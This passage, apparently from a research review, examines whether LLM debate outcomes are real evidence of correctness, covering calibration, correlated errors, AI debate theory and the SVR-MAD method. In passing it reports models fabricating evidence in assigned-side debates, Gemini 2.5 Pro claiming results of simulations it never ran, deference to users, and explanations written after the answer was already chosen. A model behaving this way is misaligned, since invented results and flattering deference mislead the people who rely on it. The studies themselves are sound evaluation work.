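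Kawada and Kellis themselves concede that when advice lowers a model's accuracy, the fault may arise "through miscalibration of q or through the operator itself", where q is the prior distribution and the operator is the way the model updates. To tell these apart, one would need both kinds of measurement on the same model and the same questions:

1. Draw questions at random, without regard to whether the model gets them right, and record its prior log-odds.
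2. Send it messages from a real source that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.
3. Using the answer key, find the weight on the prior log-odds that best predicts which answers are correct once the message is known.
4. Compare that with the weight the model actually uses, and check whether its final probabilities are calibrated.

If a model gives its prior a weight of 0.3, the discount is a correction if the best weight is also 0.3, but it discards much useful information if the best weight is 0.8. The existing arithmetic results can't show which is the case, because the researchers concentrated on problems that a model got right in 10 to 90 percent of its attempts, and selecting problems by success changes how often answers given with a particular confidence are correct.

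### Ordinary evidence moves models too little

Models don't overreact to every kind of evidence. Imran and colleagues measured how far a sentence of evidence shifts a model between two alternatives, using 6,460 combinations of alternatives, evidence and preceding conversation. For each combination, they computed an expected and an observed update. The expected update is the log likelihood ratio from the model's own probabilities for the evidence. The observed update is the change in the model's log-odds between the alternatives. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed updates.

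The correlation between observed and expected updates rose steadily with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion parameters. But correlation doesn't measure the size of the updates, so a model whose log-odds always moved exactly half as far as they should would still have a correlation of 1. The slope of observed against expected updates does measure their size, and it was between 0.30 and 0.48 in the ten models for which Imran and colleagues tabulate it. At a slope of 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by ten multiplies them by about three.

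So these models moved too little, while Gemma 3 moved too far when an adviser disagreed. The results are compatible because Imran and colleagues tested only pretrained models, the newest from 2024, and used plain text as evidence rather than another model's verdict. Kumaran and colleagues suspect that post-training on human preferences makes models too deferential. Atwell and colleagues found some evidence of deference when they attributed the same opinion to an unnamed user instead of a named third party. This raised the log-odds of the favoured outcome by a further 0.07 in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 0.62 in a small Llama model.

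The probabilities that models state don't follow Bayes' rule closely either. In the coherence test by Atwell and colleagues, the typical error (root mean square) was 20 points for GPT-4o mini, 27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45 for Mistral 7B.

### Reasoning makes the arithmetic right

Some of these failures are calculation errors, which newer models can avoid. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, built artificial worlds in which a model must identify a protein from the results of experiments. The protein classes are fictional, so the model can't rely on memory. The prompt contains the prior for each of eight classes and everything needed to calculate how likely each result is. The model chooses experiments and reports the posterior after each result.

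Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models tested ended up giving the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian program did. With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 families, computed nearly exact posteriors. In a harder version that requires simulation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation but reported results from simulations it had never run. When it could run Python code, it matched the Bayesian program.

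The prior weights measured by Kawada and Kellis may not apply to models that think at length. On their science problems, ten of the twelve models typically used no more than 33 of the 4,096 tokens available for working. Gemma-4-31B used more, and its rate of adopting wrong answers fell from 45 to 21 percent as it worked longer.

But a debate doesn't include the numbers given in the protein task. If nobody has measured how often a model's challengers object to correct answers and how often to wrong ones, the model can't work out those rates by reasoning.

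Filbry and colleagues also tested coherence with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that each look fair by someone's stated probabilities but together guarantee a loss. If a model gives two mutually exclusive events probabilities of 60 and 50 percent, anyone can sell it bets on both for a total of 1.10, and the bets will pay out at most 1. When the researchers asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, they could usually build a Dutch book in more than half of the cases. Within one conversation, they could do so in 10 percent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one case out of 30 for Gemma 4. A debate system that reads the prior in one conversation and the posterior in another is therefore likely to show some inconsistency that the debate didn't cause.

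### When both debaters expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tracked the confidence of ten models across 60 debates on policy questions. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, both sides privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100.

One side wins each debate, so calibrated confidences must average 50 percent over both sides, and overconfidence can be measured without judging who won. The models' average confidence was 72.9 percent after the opening speeches and 83.3 percent at the end. In 61.7 percent of the debates, both sides finished at 75 percent or more. Prasad and Nguyen call this logically impossible, which is a little too strong, because each side gave its number before reading the other's latest speech and so had different information. Calibrated confidences would still average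 50 percent despite that difference.

The rise in confidence also violates Bayes' rule. A debater who expects to be more confident after the next round should already be more confident now, so the expected change is always zero. But in debates between two copies of the same model, average confidence rose from 64.1 to 75.2 percent. When the researchers told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50 percent, average confidence still rose from 50.0 to 57.1 percent. It also rose when both sides could see each other's confidence.

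The models are from 2024 and early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. They estimated their chance of winning, not the probability that an answer is correct, and they argued for sides they hadn't chosen. Writing speeches for one side might raise a model's confidence much as seeing its own answer does, but the experiment didn't test that. Still, a model's reported confidence after a debate is a poor substitute for a posterior, since it can rise simply because the model has argued for a side.

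### Why coherent updates can still give wrong posteriors

Even a model that updated perfectly would carry any calibration error in its prior into its posterior. Filbry and colleagues therefore call calibration "an external and orthogonal criterion".

A coherent model's own probabilities also give no reason to expect that the debate will correct its confidence. The expected change is zero, so a model that starts at 95 percent has an expected posterior of 95 percent. In the earlier example, where only 60 percent of such answers are correct, the computed posteriors average 94.6 percent, still almost 35 points too high.

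Training can make a model more coherent without making it more accurate. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. Their probabilities drifted at first, although they had received no new information, and then settled. Fine-tuning reduced the drift but left accuracy about the same. The paper also reports better calibration, but coherence doesn't guarantee it, because a model's probabilities can settle on high confidence in a wrong answer.

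Conversely, an incoherent update can give the right posterior. In the example with the raw confidence of 96.4 percent, a model that gives its prior full weight follows Bayes' rule and arrives at 87.1 percent. A model that gives the same prior a weight of 0.30 violates the rule relative to that prior but arrives at 40.5 percent, which is correct if the temperature and the adviser's accuracy are correct. A test of coherence alone would score the first model higher.

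## How much does the outcome of a debate say about who is right?

A debate outcome is evidence about an answer only if its probability depends on whether the answer is correct. For retention, the strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio

P(kept | correct) / P(kept | wrong)

If a model is as likely to keep a wrong answer through a debate as a correct one, the likelihood ratio is 1, and an answer that survives even a long debate is no more likely to be correct than it was before.

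Measuring this ratio requires running many debates on questions with known answers, chosen without regard to how the model did on them, and counting how many correct and how many wrong answers the model keeps. The counts need to be fairly large for the estimate to be precise. If a model keeps 80 of 100 correct answers and 60 of 100 wrong ones, the estimated ratio is 1.33, but the 95 percent interval still runs from about 1.1 to 1.6.

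*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) attributes 65 of 100 failed debates to agents reinforcing each other's wrong assumptions, but a sample of failures can't show how often agents reinforce each other's right ones. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that in debates where copies of a small Qwen model initially disagreed, wrong peers talked the correct agent out of its answer in 35 to 40 percent of cases. To calculate the likelihood ratio, we would also need to know how often correct peers talk a wrong agent out of its answer.

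The test questions must also resemble the one at hand, and the same model must answer them. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, had teams of models solve logic puzzles in which every character is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. The agents discussed one character at a time, and each could then revise its verdict. Agents that began a round in a correct majority were still correct afterwards in more than 97 percent of cases, whichever model they ran on. Agents in a wrong majority stayed wrong in 66 percent of cases if they ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in 96 percent in one team's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a weaker model. From these rates, standing by the majority's verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 for the stronger model and barely above 1 for the weaker one. (The true ratios may be slightly higher, since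 some agents that stayed wrong may have moved from one wrong role to another.)

### Counting the same overconfidence twice

A model that is too sure of an answer will tend to state high confidence before the debate and defend the answer during it. Suppose that, among the answers it states at 95 percent confidence, a model keeps 90 percent of the correct ones and 88 percent of the wrong ones when challenged. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90/0.88, or 1.02, rather than the 4/3 in the earlier examples. If 60 percent of these answers are correct, surviving a challenge raises the probability that an answer is correct to only 60.5 percent, compared with 66.7 percent at a ratio of 4/3.

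Suppose this model also gives 500 answers at a lower confidence, and 100 of them are correct. Someone who pooled all its answers could still measure a ratio of 4/3.

| Stated confidence | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 270 of 300 (90%) | 176 of 200 (88%) | 1.02 |
| 55% | 50 of 100 (50%) | 184 of 400 (46%) | 1.09 |
| All answers | 320 of 400 (80%) | 360 of 600 (60%) | 1.33 |

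The pooled ratio is much higher because correct answers are more often confident ones, and the model keeps confident answers more often. But the prior already reflects that confidence, so applying the pooled ratio to it counts the confidence twice. This error comes on top of any calibration error in the prior. Measuring the ratio among answers with similar confidence avoids the double counting but requires many more test questions.

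Real models seem to stay confident when challenged. In *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026), two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, debated 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model answered, and if the other disagreed, they exchanged arguments for up to four rounds. The models were generally about as confident in their wrong initial answers as in their correct ones. A model's confidence did not fall when it defended its answer against criticism, and when it changed its answer, it was often more confident in the new answer than it had been in the old one. The prompt told the first speaker to be self-confident, which may explain some of this. Still, a model's confidence after such a debate is not an independent check on its confidence beforehand.

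The models also yielded more often to more confident opponents. Vamosi and Forkert couldn't tell whether confident critiques were better or whether the models were responding to the stated number. Responding to the number would be reasonable if a critic's confidence were a good guide to the quality of its arguments. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak link between the two, though it measured confidence by token probabilities rather than by what the critic stated. In its debates about essay scores, one GPT-4o-mini agent argued for a score range and another criticised its reading. A different model then rated the reasoning of both.

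| | Agent making the case | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between token probabilities and rated quality | 0.335 | 0.177 |
| AUROC for detecting serious failures, such as invented evidence | 0.804 | 0.634 |

These figures are probably too favorable, because each comes from the best of many confidence measures the researchers tried. The results also cover only essay scoring and don't include whether the final scores were right, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio for a debate outcome from them. But they suggest that a confident critic deserves little extra weight.

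### Challengers that make the same mistakes

In the earlier example, confidence in the answer rose from a prior of 60 percent to 66.7 percent when the model kept its answer after one challenge, and to 72.7 percent when it did so again after a second. The second increase assumes that the two challenges were conditionally independent. Challenges from copies of one model are unlikely to be, because the copies tend to raise the same objections.

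Suppose each new challenger has a 75 percent chance of repeating an objection that the model has already rejected, and that the model always rejects it again. Otherwise the objection is new, and the usual survival rates apply: 80 percent for a correct answer and 60 percent for a wrong one. After the model has kept its answer once, the chance that the answer survives the next challenge is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95 if it is correct and 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.90 if it is wrong. Each further challenge that the answer survives therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06.

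| Retentions | If challenges are independent | If 75% are repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 72.7% | 67.9% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 75.5% |

A challenger may also fail to object because it makes the same mistake. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites a comparison of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with one third by chance. This was more common between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture.

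We can work out what this does to the value of agreement. Suppose two models are each right on 70 percent of four-option questions.

- If their errors are entirely independent, the second model agrees with a correct answer 70 percent of the time and with a wrong one 10 percent of the time, so agreement has a likelihood ratio of 7.
- If they choose the same wrong answer in 60 percent of the cases where both are wrong, the ratio falls to 3.9.
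- If they also tend to be wrong on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, it falls to 2.2.

With a prior of 70 percent, the second model's agreement raises the probability to 94 percent under the first assumption, but only to 84 percent under the last.

The correlation between the errors of two copies of a model can be higher than 0.5. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) gave one model personas such as advocate, domain expert and sceptic, and measured how strongly their errors were correlated on six sets of questions. The correlation between the advocate and the domain expert ranged from 0.67 to 0.93. The sceptic's errors were less correlated with the advocate's on some sets, with a correlation of 0.29 on one, but the correlation was 0.98 on another. Telling a copy to be sceptical therefore doesn't reliably make its errors different.

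Debate itself makes errors more alike. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran debates between three copies of a model and compared them with a control in which the same agents reconsidered their answers equally often without seeing one another's. They then estimated how many independent voters the three agents were worth:

effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness. The formula gives 3 effective voters if ρ is zero and 1 if the agents are always right or wrong together. On questions where the agents disagreed at first, twelve rounds of debate left 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, depending on the model. In the control, where agents reconsidered alone, 1.70 to 2.10 remained. After the twelve rounds, between 94 and 99 percent of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36 percent in the control.

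A unanimous verdict after a long debate of this kind should therefore count as roughly one opinion. In three-round debates that began with a two-to-one split and ended in unanimity, the group settled on the majority's original answer 73 to 83 percent of the time. Unanimous wrong answers were also 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than in the control. The models had only 8 to 10 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for larger ones.

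### Arguments chosen to persuade

Debaters choose which relevant facts to present, so the judge doesn't see a random sample. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model this for debates in which two AI systems argue before a judge. In their simplest case, a claim is either true or false, and many conditionally independent facts bear on it. Each fact's weight of evidence is its log likelihood ratio, which is positive if the fact supports the claim and negative if it counts against it. The debaters know all the facts, and each can reveal N of them. They can't lie, because the opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check it.

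The judge adds up the weights, so each debater does best to reveal the strongest facts on its own side. With optimal play,

judge's final log-odds = prior log-odds + N strongest weights in favour − N strongest weights against

The right answer in this model is the probability that the judge would reach after hearing every fact. The judge's error is therefore the difference between the evidence that each side had no time to present:

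full-evidence log-odds − judge's log-odds = unheard evidence in favour − unheard evidence against

For example, suppose a true claim has a prior of 50 percent. Ten facts support it, each with a weight of 0.4, and two count against it, each with a weight of 1.5. All the evidence together gives log-odds of 4 − 3 = 1, or a probability of 73 percent.

| Facts each side can present | In favour | Against | Judge's probability |
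|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 10% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 27% |
| 8 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 55% |
| 10 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 73% |

In a short debate, the wrong side wins without saying anything false, because it needs only two arguments to make its case. The right side is favoured if the debate is long enough for both sides to present nearly everything, or if the evidence left out is about equally strong on both sides. In the model, the judge can also tell whether the debate can stop. If each side presents its facts from strongest to weakest, none of its later facts can be stronger than its latest one. After two rounds here, the losing side's latest fact still had a weight of 0.4, so eight more rounds could add up to 3.2, easily enough to reverse the result.

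The judge in this model takes each fact at face value, whereas a more sophisticated judge would allow for the debaters having picked their best material. The judge also starts from the correct prior, and Kovařík and Carey suggest studying biased priors. In the log-odds formula, an error in the judge's prior carries over unchanged into the verdict.

Without conditional independence, debates can fail in worse ways. Kovařík and Carey construct three kinds of difficult questions:

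- **One side needs a longer argument.** If a claim is true only when ten conditions all hold, the honest debater has to establish all ten, while the opponent only has to avoid mentioning them.
- **The answer depends on the last fact.** Suppose the question is whether an odd number of switches are on, and each is equally likely to be on or off. Until the debaters have revealed every switch, the judge should stay at 50 percent. If switches are usually off, the judge may instead be confident all along but change sides whenever the debaters reveal one that is on.
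- **A debater can stall.** It may raise an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The honest debater then has to spend a turn explaining the solution, and the debate may end before the main argument does.

One practical test is to reverse the order in which the debaters speak. If this changes the result a lot, the result probably doesn't show who is right.

Language models can also invent facts, although the formal model of debate assumes that debaters cannot. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, ran debates about whether answers from GPT-4 contained errors. When told to defend opposite positions, the two debaters often fabricated evidence and made overconfident claims. For four of six pairs of models, these debates scored 14 to 45 points below the better single model on a measure of error detection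 that gives extra weight to catching every error.

The theory in the same paper shows why competition alone does not guarantee an informative debate. If debaters care only about winning and would send the same messages whether the claim is true or false, the messages have a likelihood ratio of 1 and the judge should ignore them. Chen and colleagues prove that this is always a possible equilibrium, but not that debaters will reach it. They note that other experiments found competitive debates informative.

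The reasons a model gives for changing its answer can also be misleading. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages. In 49 to 65 percent of the answer changes in debates, the agent already favoured its new answer before writing any reasoning of its own. A thoughtful explanation of a change is therefore little reason to trust the change.

### Does debate add anything to a vote?

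*Debate or Vote* offers a simple theory in which debate doesn't make agents more accurate on average. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. After each round, the agent increases each answer's weight by the number of agents, including itself, that gave that answer.

Suppose there are two possible answers and five identical agents, each with a weight of 6 on the correct answer and 4 on the wrong one, so each answers correctly with probability 60 percent. On average, three of the five give the correct answer. Adding these answers to the weights gives averages of 9 and 6 after one round, so the expected probability of a correct answer is still 60 percent. The process is a martingale, like the running total in Dawid's proof. The theorem requires only that each agent be as likely to be correct as the agents it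 listens to are on average, which holds for identical agents.

Retention is still some evidence that an answer is correct. In the example, an agent keeps a correct answer with probability 0.63 and a wrong one with probability 0.44, so the likelihood ratio is 1.42 even though the debate leaves overall accuracy at 60 percent. Asking the agent again without any debate would give slightly stronger evidence, because it would repeat a correct answer with probability 0.6 and a wrong one with probability 0.4, a ratio of 1.5.

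Experiments with five copies of a small model on seven tests fit the theory fairly well.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Debate beat voting on some tests, such as medical questions for the Qwen model. But on arithmetic, Qwen's majority vote was right 99 percent of the time, while the standard debate reached 76 percent after two rounds.

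The main weakness of the theory is that its agents count answers and ignore arguments, so a correct answer has no advantage beyond the number of agents who give it. If good arguments tend to be more persuasive than bad ones, the martingale property no longer holds and accuracy should rise. To show how much this matters, the researchers used the answer key to stop any agent that reached the correct answer from changing it. After five rounds, accuracy on a formal logic test was 68 percent, compared with 50 percent in an ordinary debate. Nobody has an answer key in practice, so the question is whether correct arguments can also help agents keep correct answers.

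### Where correct answers have an advantage

In the logic puzzles of Wu and colleagues, debate apparently did move agents toward the correct answer. The average accuracy of individual agents rose from 35 to 77 percent on puzzles with four characters, and from 23 to 45 percent on puzzles with eight. If the agents' beliefs had followed a martingale, these averages would have stayed flat. Accuracy probably rose because an agent can check a proposed role against the characters' statements, which makes a correct argument easier to defend than a wrong one. Some of the gain may also come from going through the characters one at a time, which the agents hadn't done in their initial answers. The controlled comparisons all varied the debate, so they can't show how much each of these contributed.

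Even here, agents rarely overturned a wrong majority, though these corrections contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change. The team's initial accuracy was the strongest predictor of its final accuracy. Showing agents each other's confidence, changing the order of discussion or adding a second pass made no significant difference.

In Vamosi and Forkert's experiment, debate raised the accuracy of the DeepSeek model from 78.0 to 87.5 percent and that of the stronger Qwen3 model from 84.2 to 89.4 percent. When the models disagreed at first, changes from a wrong answer to a correct one were far more common than the reverse. In 577 cases, debate corrected a first speaker that had been more than 90 percent confident in a wrong answer. Debate can therefore overcome badly inflated confidence, but this count isn't enough to calculate a likelihood ratio, because it leaves out the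 confident correct answers that debate overturned and the confident wrong answers that survived.

The two models had different training, which probably helped. Chen and colleagues estimated that always picking the right member of a pair of different models would produce 18 to 77 percent fewer errors than using the better model alone. They could realise some of this gain by telling debaters to add missing evidence and concede good points rather than try to win. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* reaches a similar conclusion for mathematics, finding that debate works when agents give each other new information without making each other's answers unstable.

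Batra and colleagues found that debate between copies of a model beat an initial majority vote by only about one percentage point for two models, and by half a point for a third, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Debate seems most useful when participants know different things or can check each other's claims, and neither is usually true of copies of one model trying to recall an obscure fact.

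### Human and AI judges

The same distinction may explain why human judges can benefit more from debate than AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. One statement in each pair was true, and the judges chose between them before and after reading the debate.

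| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvements for humans and GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma were statistically significant, but the decline for Claude Sonnet 4 was not. Humans who heard from only one AI adviser, which argued for a single statement, did not improve.

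If the judges are equally accurate whichever statement is true, these figures give the likelihood ratio of a verdict. For a human judge after the debate, it is 0.576/0.424, or 1.36, about as weak as the retention in the invented example. For GPT-5.2 it is 9.4, but it was already 5.6 before the debate, so most of it comes from what the model already knew. A high ratio after a debate therefore doesn't show that the debate itself provided strong evidence.

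Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Their AI judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training. In earlier experiments where debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, debate helped AI judges too. The human result is also limited, because the researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about each topic, which left more errors to correct than there might be elsewhere.

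The researchers also gave some AI judges a true belief about the topic and others a false one, then had panels of these judges discuss the debates. We can calculate likelihood ratios for retention from how often judges in the minority kept their answers.

| Panel | Correct minority judges who kept their answer | Wrong minority judges who kept theirs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 74.2% | 82.3% | 0.90 |
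| Seven copies of one model | 83.5% | 91.4% | 0.91 |
| Three judges from mixed models | 81.3% | 74.2% | 1.10 |
| Seven judges from mixed models | 88.9% | 72.2% | 1.23 |

In panels made up of copies of one model, a minority judge who stood firm was slightly more likely to be wrong, while in mixed panels standing firm was evidence of being right. The difference was statistically clear only for panels of seven, and the mixed panels also had varied personas, so the choice of models may not fully explain it. If the estimates for single-model panels are right, a system that treated a minority judge's firmness on those panels as support for the judge's answer would raise its confidence when it should lower it.

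## Should an answer be trusted because it survived challenges?

SVR-MAD (survival rate multi-agent debate), which Jiang and colleagues published in May 2026, treats an agent's firmness under challenge as support for its answer. It mainly aims to reduce the messages and prompt text that debates require. If six agents all read one another's reasoning, each round takes 30 messages, and the prompts keep growing. Some other methods save messages by letting confident agents skip the debate. Jiang and colleagues argue that confidence before a debate is a poor guide when models hallucinate, so they look at how an agent responds to a challenge.

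An agent's survival rate is

SVR = (r − c) / D

where r is the number of debates in which it kept its answer, c is the number in which it changed it, and D is the total. An agent that always keeps its answer has an SVR of 1, and one that always changes it has an SVR of −1. Keeping it in two debates out of three gives 0.33.

### How SVR-MAD chooses an answer

1. Several agents answer the question independently, and the program groups identical answers into clusters.
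2. Each agent gets a starting score from a prior signal, such as its lowest token log-likelihood.
3. The program picks a high-scoring agent and has other agents challenge it, one at a time. After each challenge, the agent either keeps its answer or changes it.
4. The program calculates the agent's SVR and revises its score.
5. If the agent has kept its answer against every challenger, and has faced enough of them, the program accepts that answer and stops.
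6. Otherwise it moves on to the agent that now looks most promising, until it has used up its budget of messages.
7. If no agent has passed by then, a vote decides.

Jiang and colleagues ran the method with two open models from 2025. They required an answer to survive two challenges with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and three with DeepSeek-V3.1. Each round includes that many challenges, so an agent can pass in a single round.

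The budget is S × (k + m), where S is the number of challenges per round, k is the number of clusters and m is the size of the largest one. This covers testing one agent from each cluster and then every member of the largest cluster. With six agents who don't all agree, k + m is between 5 and 7. The method therefore uses at most 14 challenges with GPT-OSS-120B and 21 with DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with 30 messages for a single round in which every agent reads every other agent. Jiang and colleagues describe the budget as a simple rule that worked well, and leave a more principled one to future work.

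DeepSeek-V3.1 got the stricter acceptance rule because its agents disagreed on more questions. But on the mathematics test, its agents disagreed on 299 questions and the other model's on 297, a difference too small to justify treating the two models differently.

### Does survival pick out the right agent?

Jiang and colleagues compared survival with confidence by running six agents on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 short-answer olympiad problems from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). Experts altered the problems so that models couldn't answer them from memory. Jiang and colleagues sorted the questions by how many agents were right, then checked, for each signal, how often the top-ranked agent was right.

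The agent ranked first by a prior signal was right on 67 to 87 percent of easy questions, depending on the signal and the model, but on only 5 to 34 percent of the hardest questions. The agent ranked first by SVR was right on 47 to 49 percent of the hardest questions.

In the hardest group, only one of the six agents has the correct answer, so a random choice would be right 17 percent of the time. The agent ranked first by a prior signal was right only 5 percent of the time, so ranking first by that signal is evidence against an agent. SVR did far better, but the agent with the best survival record was still wrong slightly more often than right, with 48 percent accuracy. At that rate, a correct agent is about 4.6 times as likely to come first as any particular wrong one.

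The results on easy questions are weaker evidence of how well the prior signals work than they seem. If four of six agents are right, choosing one at random succeeds 67 percent of the time, and if five are right, 83 percent. Much of the apparent success of confidence on these questions could come from having so many correct agents to choose from.

Other evidence suggests that confidence is a poor guide to which answers are correct in models that reason at length. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that confidence scores clustered around 93 to 95 percent whether the answer was right or wrong. Their AUROC was 0.57, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

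Sorting questions by the number of correct agents selects on the outcome, but the comparison with SVR is still useful because all the signals ranked the same agents on the same questions. However, users of the method don't know how many agents are right. If five agents agree and one dissents, the question could be easy, with one agent mistaken, or hard, with five agents sharing a mistake.

### Accuracy and cost

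Jiang and colleagues tested the whole method, SVR-MAD, on IMO-AnswerBench and on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many academic subjects. It matched or exceeded the accuracy of the most accurate competing debate method with up to 61 percent fewer tokens.

Jiang and colleagues compared SVR-MAD with Chen and colleagues' method, in which a model skips the debate if it is confident enough. They started with a cut-off that let 90 percent of questions skip the debate, then lowered that share in steps of 10 points until the method either matched SVR-MAD's accuracy or used more tokens. The final shares were 50 to 70 percent. This tuning used results on the test questions themselves, an advantage the method wouldn't have in practice. Even so, no cut-off made it at least as accurate as SVR-MAD with fewer tokens.

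However, the comparison covers only half of Chen and colleagues' method. The other half shortens the messages by keeping the passages that get the most attention from a model. Jiang and colleagues left it out because it would have taken a lot of compute on models of this size. They also kept both models at medium reasoning effort because, at higher settings, the models often reached the 16,384-token limit before producing an answer.

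Their ablation, which replaced SVR to see how much it matters, is more informative about survival itself. They kept the rest of the procedure but used one of three measures of the agent's confidence after each debate, averaged over its debates: lowest token log-likelihood, perplexity or self-reported confidence. For each version, they tried thresholds that accepted between 10 and 90 percent of answers, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain the results.

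| Advantage of SVR over the best alternative | IMO-AnswerBench | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy of each | 3.37 points | 1.13 points |
| Accuracy at the same token cost | 8.75 points | 2.25 points |

The 3.37-point difference amounts to ten of the 297 mathematics questions. It would be clearly more than luck only if there were at most about 20 questions that one version got right and the other got wrong, with SVR right on 15 of those 20. The advantage at equal cost is 26 questions, which is harder to attribute to chance.

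An agent's behavior under challenge therefore seems to be a better signal than its confidence afterwards, at least for GPT-OSS-120B, the only model in the ablation. Every version in the ablation used the same procedure to control communication, so the ablation can't establish Jiang and colleagues' further conclusion that SVR is effective independently of that procedure.

### Is the update Bayesian?

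Jiang and colleagues call their method "Bayesian-inspired", which is fair because it starts with a number for each agent and revises it in light of evidence. But they describe the revision in two inconsistent ways, and neither is Bayes' rule.

The pseudocode adds a term from the debate to the agent's prior score, which resembles the log-odds form of Bayes' rule only if both numbers are on the log-odds scale. Suppose two agents have prior scores of −3 and −6, their lowest token log-likelihoods, and that keeping an answer adds 1 while changing it subtracts 1. If the first agent changes its answer and the second keeps it, their scores become −4 and −5, so the agent that changed its answer still ranks higher. If the prior signal had a narrower range, so that the two scores started less than 2 apart, the same debate would give the opposite ranking.

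Under the rule stated in the text, an agent's prior score counts only until its first debate, after which SVR replaces it. Under Bayes' rule, an overconfident prior carries its error into the updated score. Replacing the prior prevents this, but also discards any useful information it contained. After one survival, an agent whose calibrated prior was 90 percent gets the same score as an agent whose calibrated prior was 20 percent. The better the prior separates right answers from wrong ones, the more information is lost.

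The SVR formula also weighs evidence differently from Bayes' rule. In this table, correct answers survive each challenge 80 percent of the time and wrong ones 60 percent, as in the earlier examples. The challenges are independent, and each starts from the original answer.

| Debate record | SVR | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Kept once | 1 | 1.33 |
| Kept three times | 1 | 2.37 |
| Kept nine times, changed once | 0.80 | 6.66 |
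| Kept twice, changed once | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Kept once, changed once | 0 | 0.67 |

SVR is an average, so it doesn't grow as evidence accumulates. One survival gives the maximum score, while nine survivals and one change give a lower score, although the longer record provides evidence five times as strong. SVR also weights survivals and changes equally, but a change is much more informative at these survival rates. An agent that kept its answer twice and changed it once therefore has a positive SVR, even though its record counts slightly against the original answer.

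These distortions are smaller in practice than they may appear from the table. Agents face only a few challenges each, and requiring at least two or three survivals prevents the program from accepting an answer after one lucky survival. SVR ranks agents that have faced the same number of challenges in the same order as the likelihood ratio would, if right answers survive more often than wrong ones and the survival rates are the same for every agent.

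A Bayesian acceptance rule would begin with the error that the user is willing to tolerate. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) has a rule of this kind for sampling answers repeatedly from a model. Apart from a constant, it stops when the log likelihood ratio between the leading candidates reaches

log( (1 − δ) / δ )

where δ is the tolerated error. For an error of 10 percent this is 2.20, and for 1 percent it is 4.60. With the survival rates above and a prior of 50 percent, an answer would need eight survivals before its probability of being correct reached 90 percent. A team of six agents has only five possible challengers.

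Even a genuine posterior can be the probability of something other than the answer being correct. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a stopping rule that approximates the posterior probability that the most common answer so far is the one the model would give most often in the long run. If there are two possible answers, every long-run split between them is equally likely beforehand, and five of six samples agree, that probability is 94 percent. But a model that reliably repeats a misconception would pass this test as easily as one that reliably gives the right answer. SVR-MAD at least looks for evidence of correctness, though it doesn't convert it into a probability.

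### The missing base rate

SVR also leaves out how likely the answer was to be correct before the challenges.

Suppose someone picks one of six agents at random. The base rate for that agent is the share of the six that are right. If challenges are independent and the survival rates are 80 and 60 percent, the probability that the agent's answer is correct after it survives every challenge is as follows.

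| Agents that are right | Before any challenge | After two survivals | After three survivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 17% | 26% | 32% |
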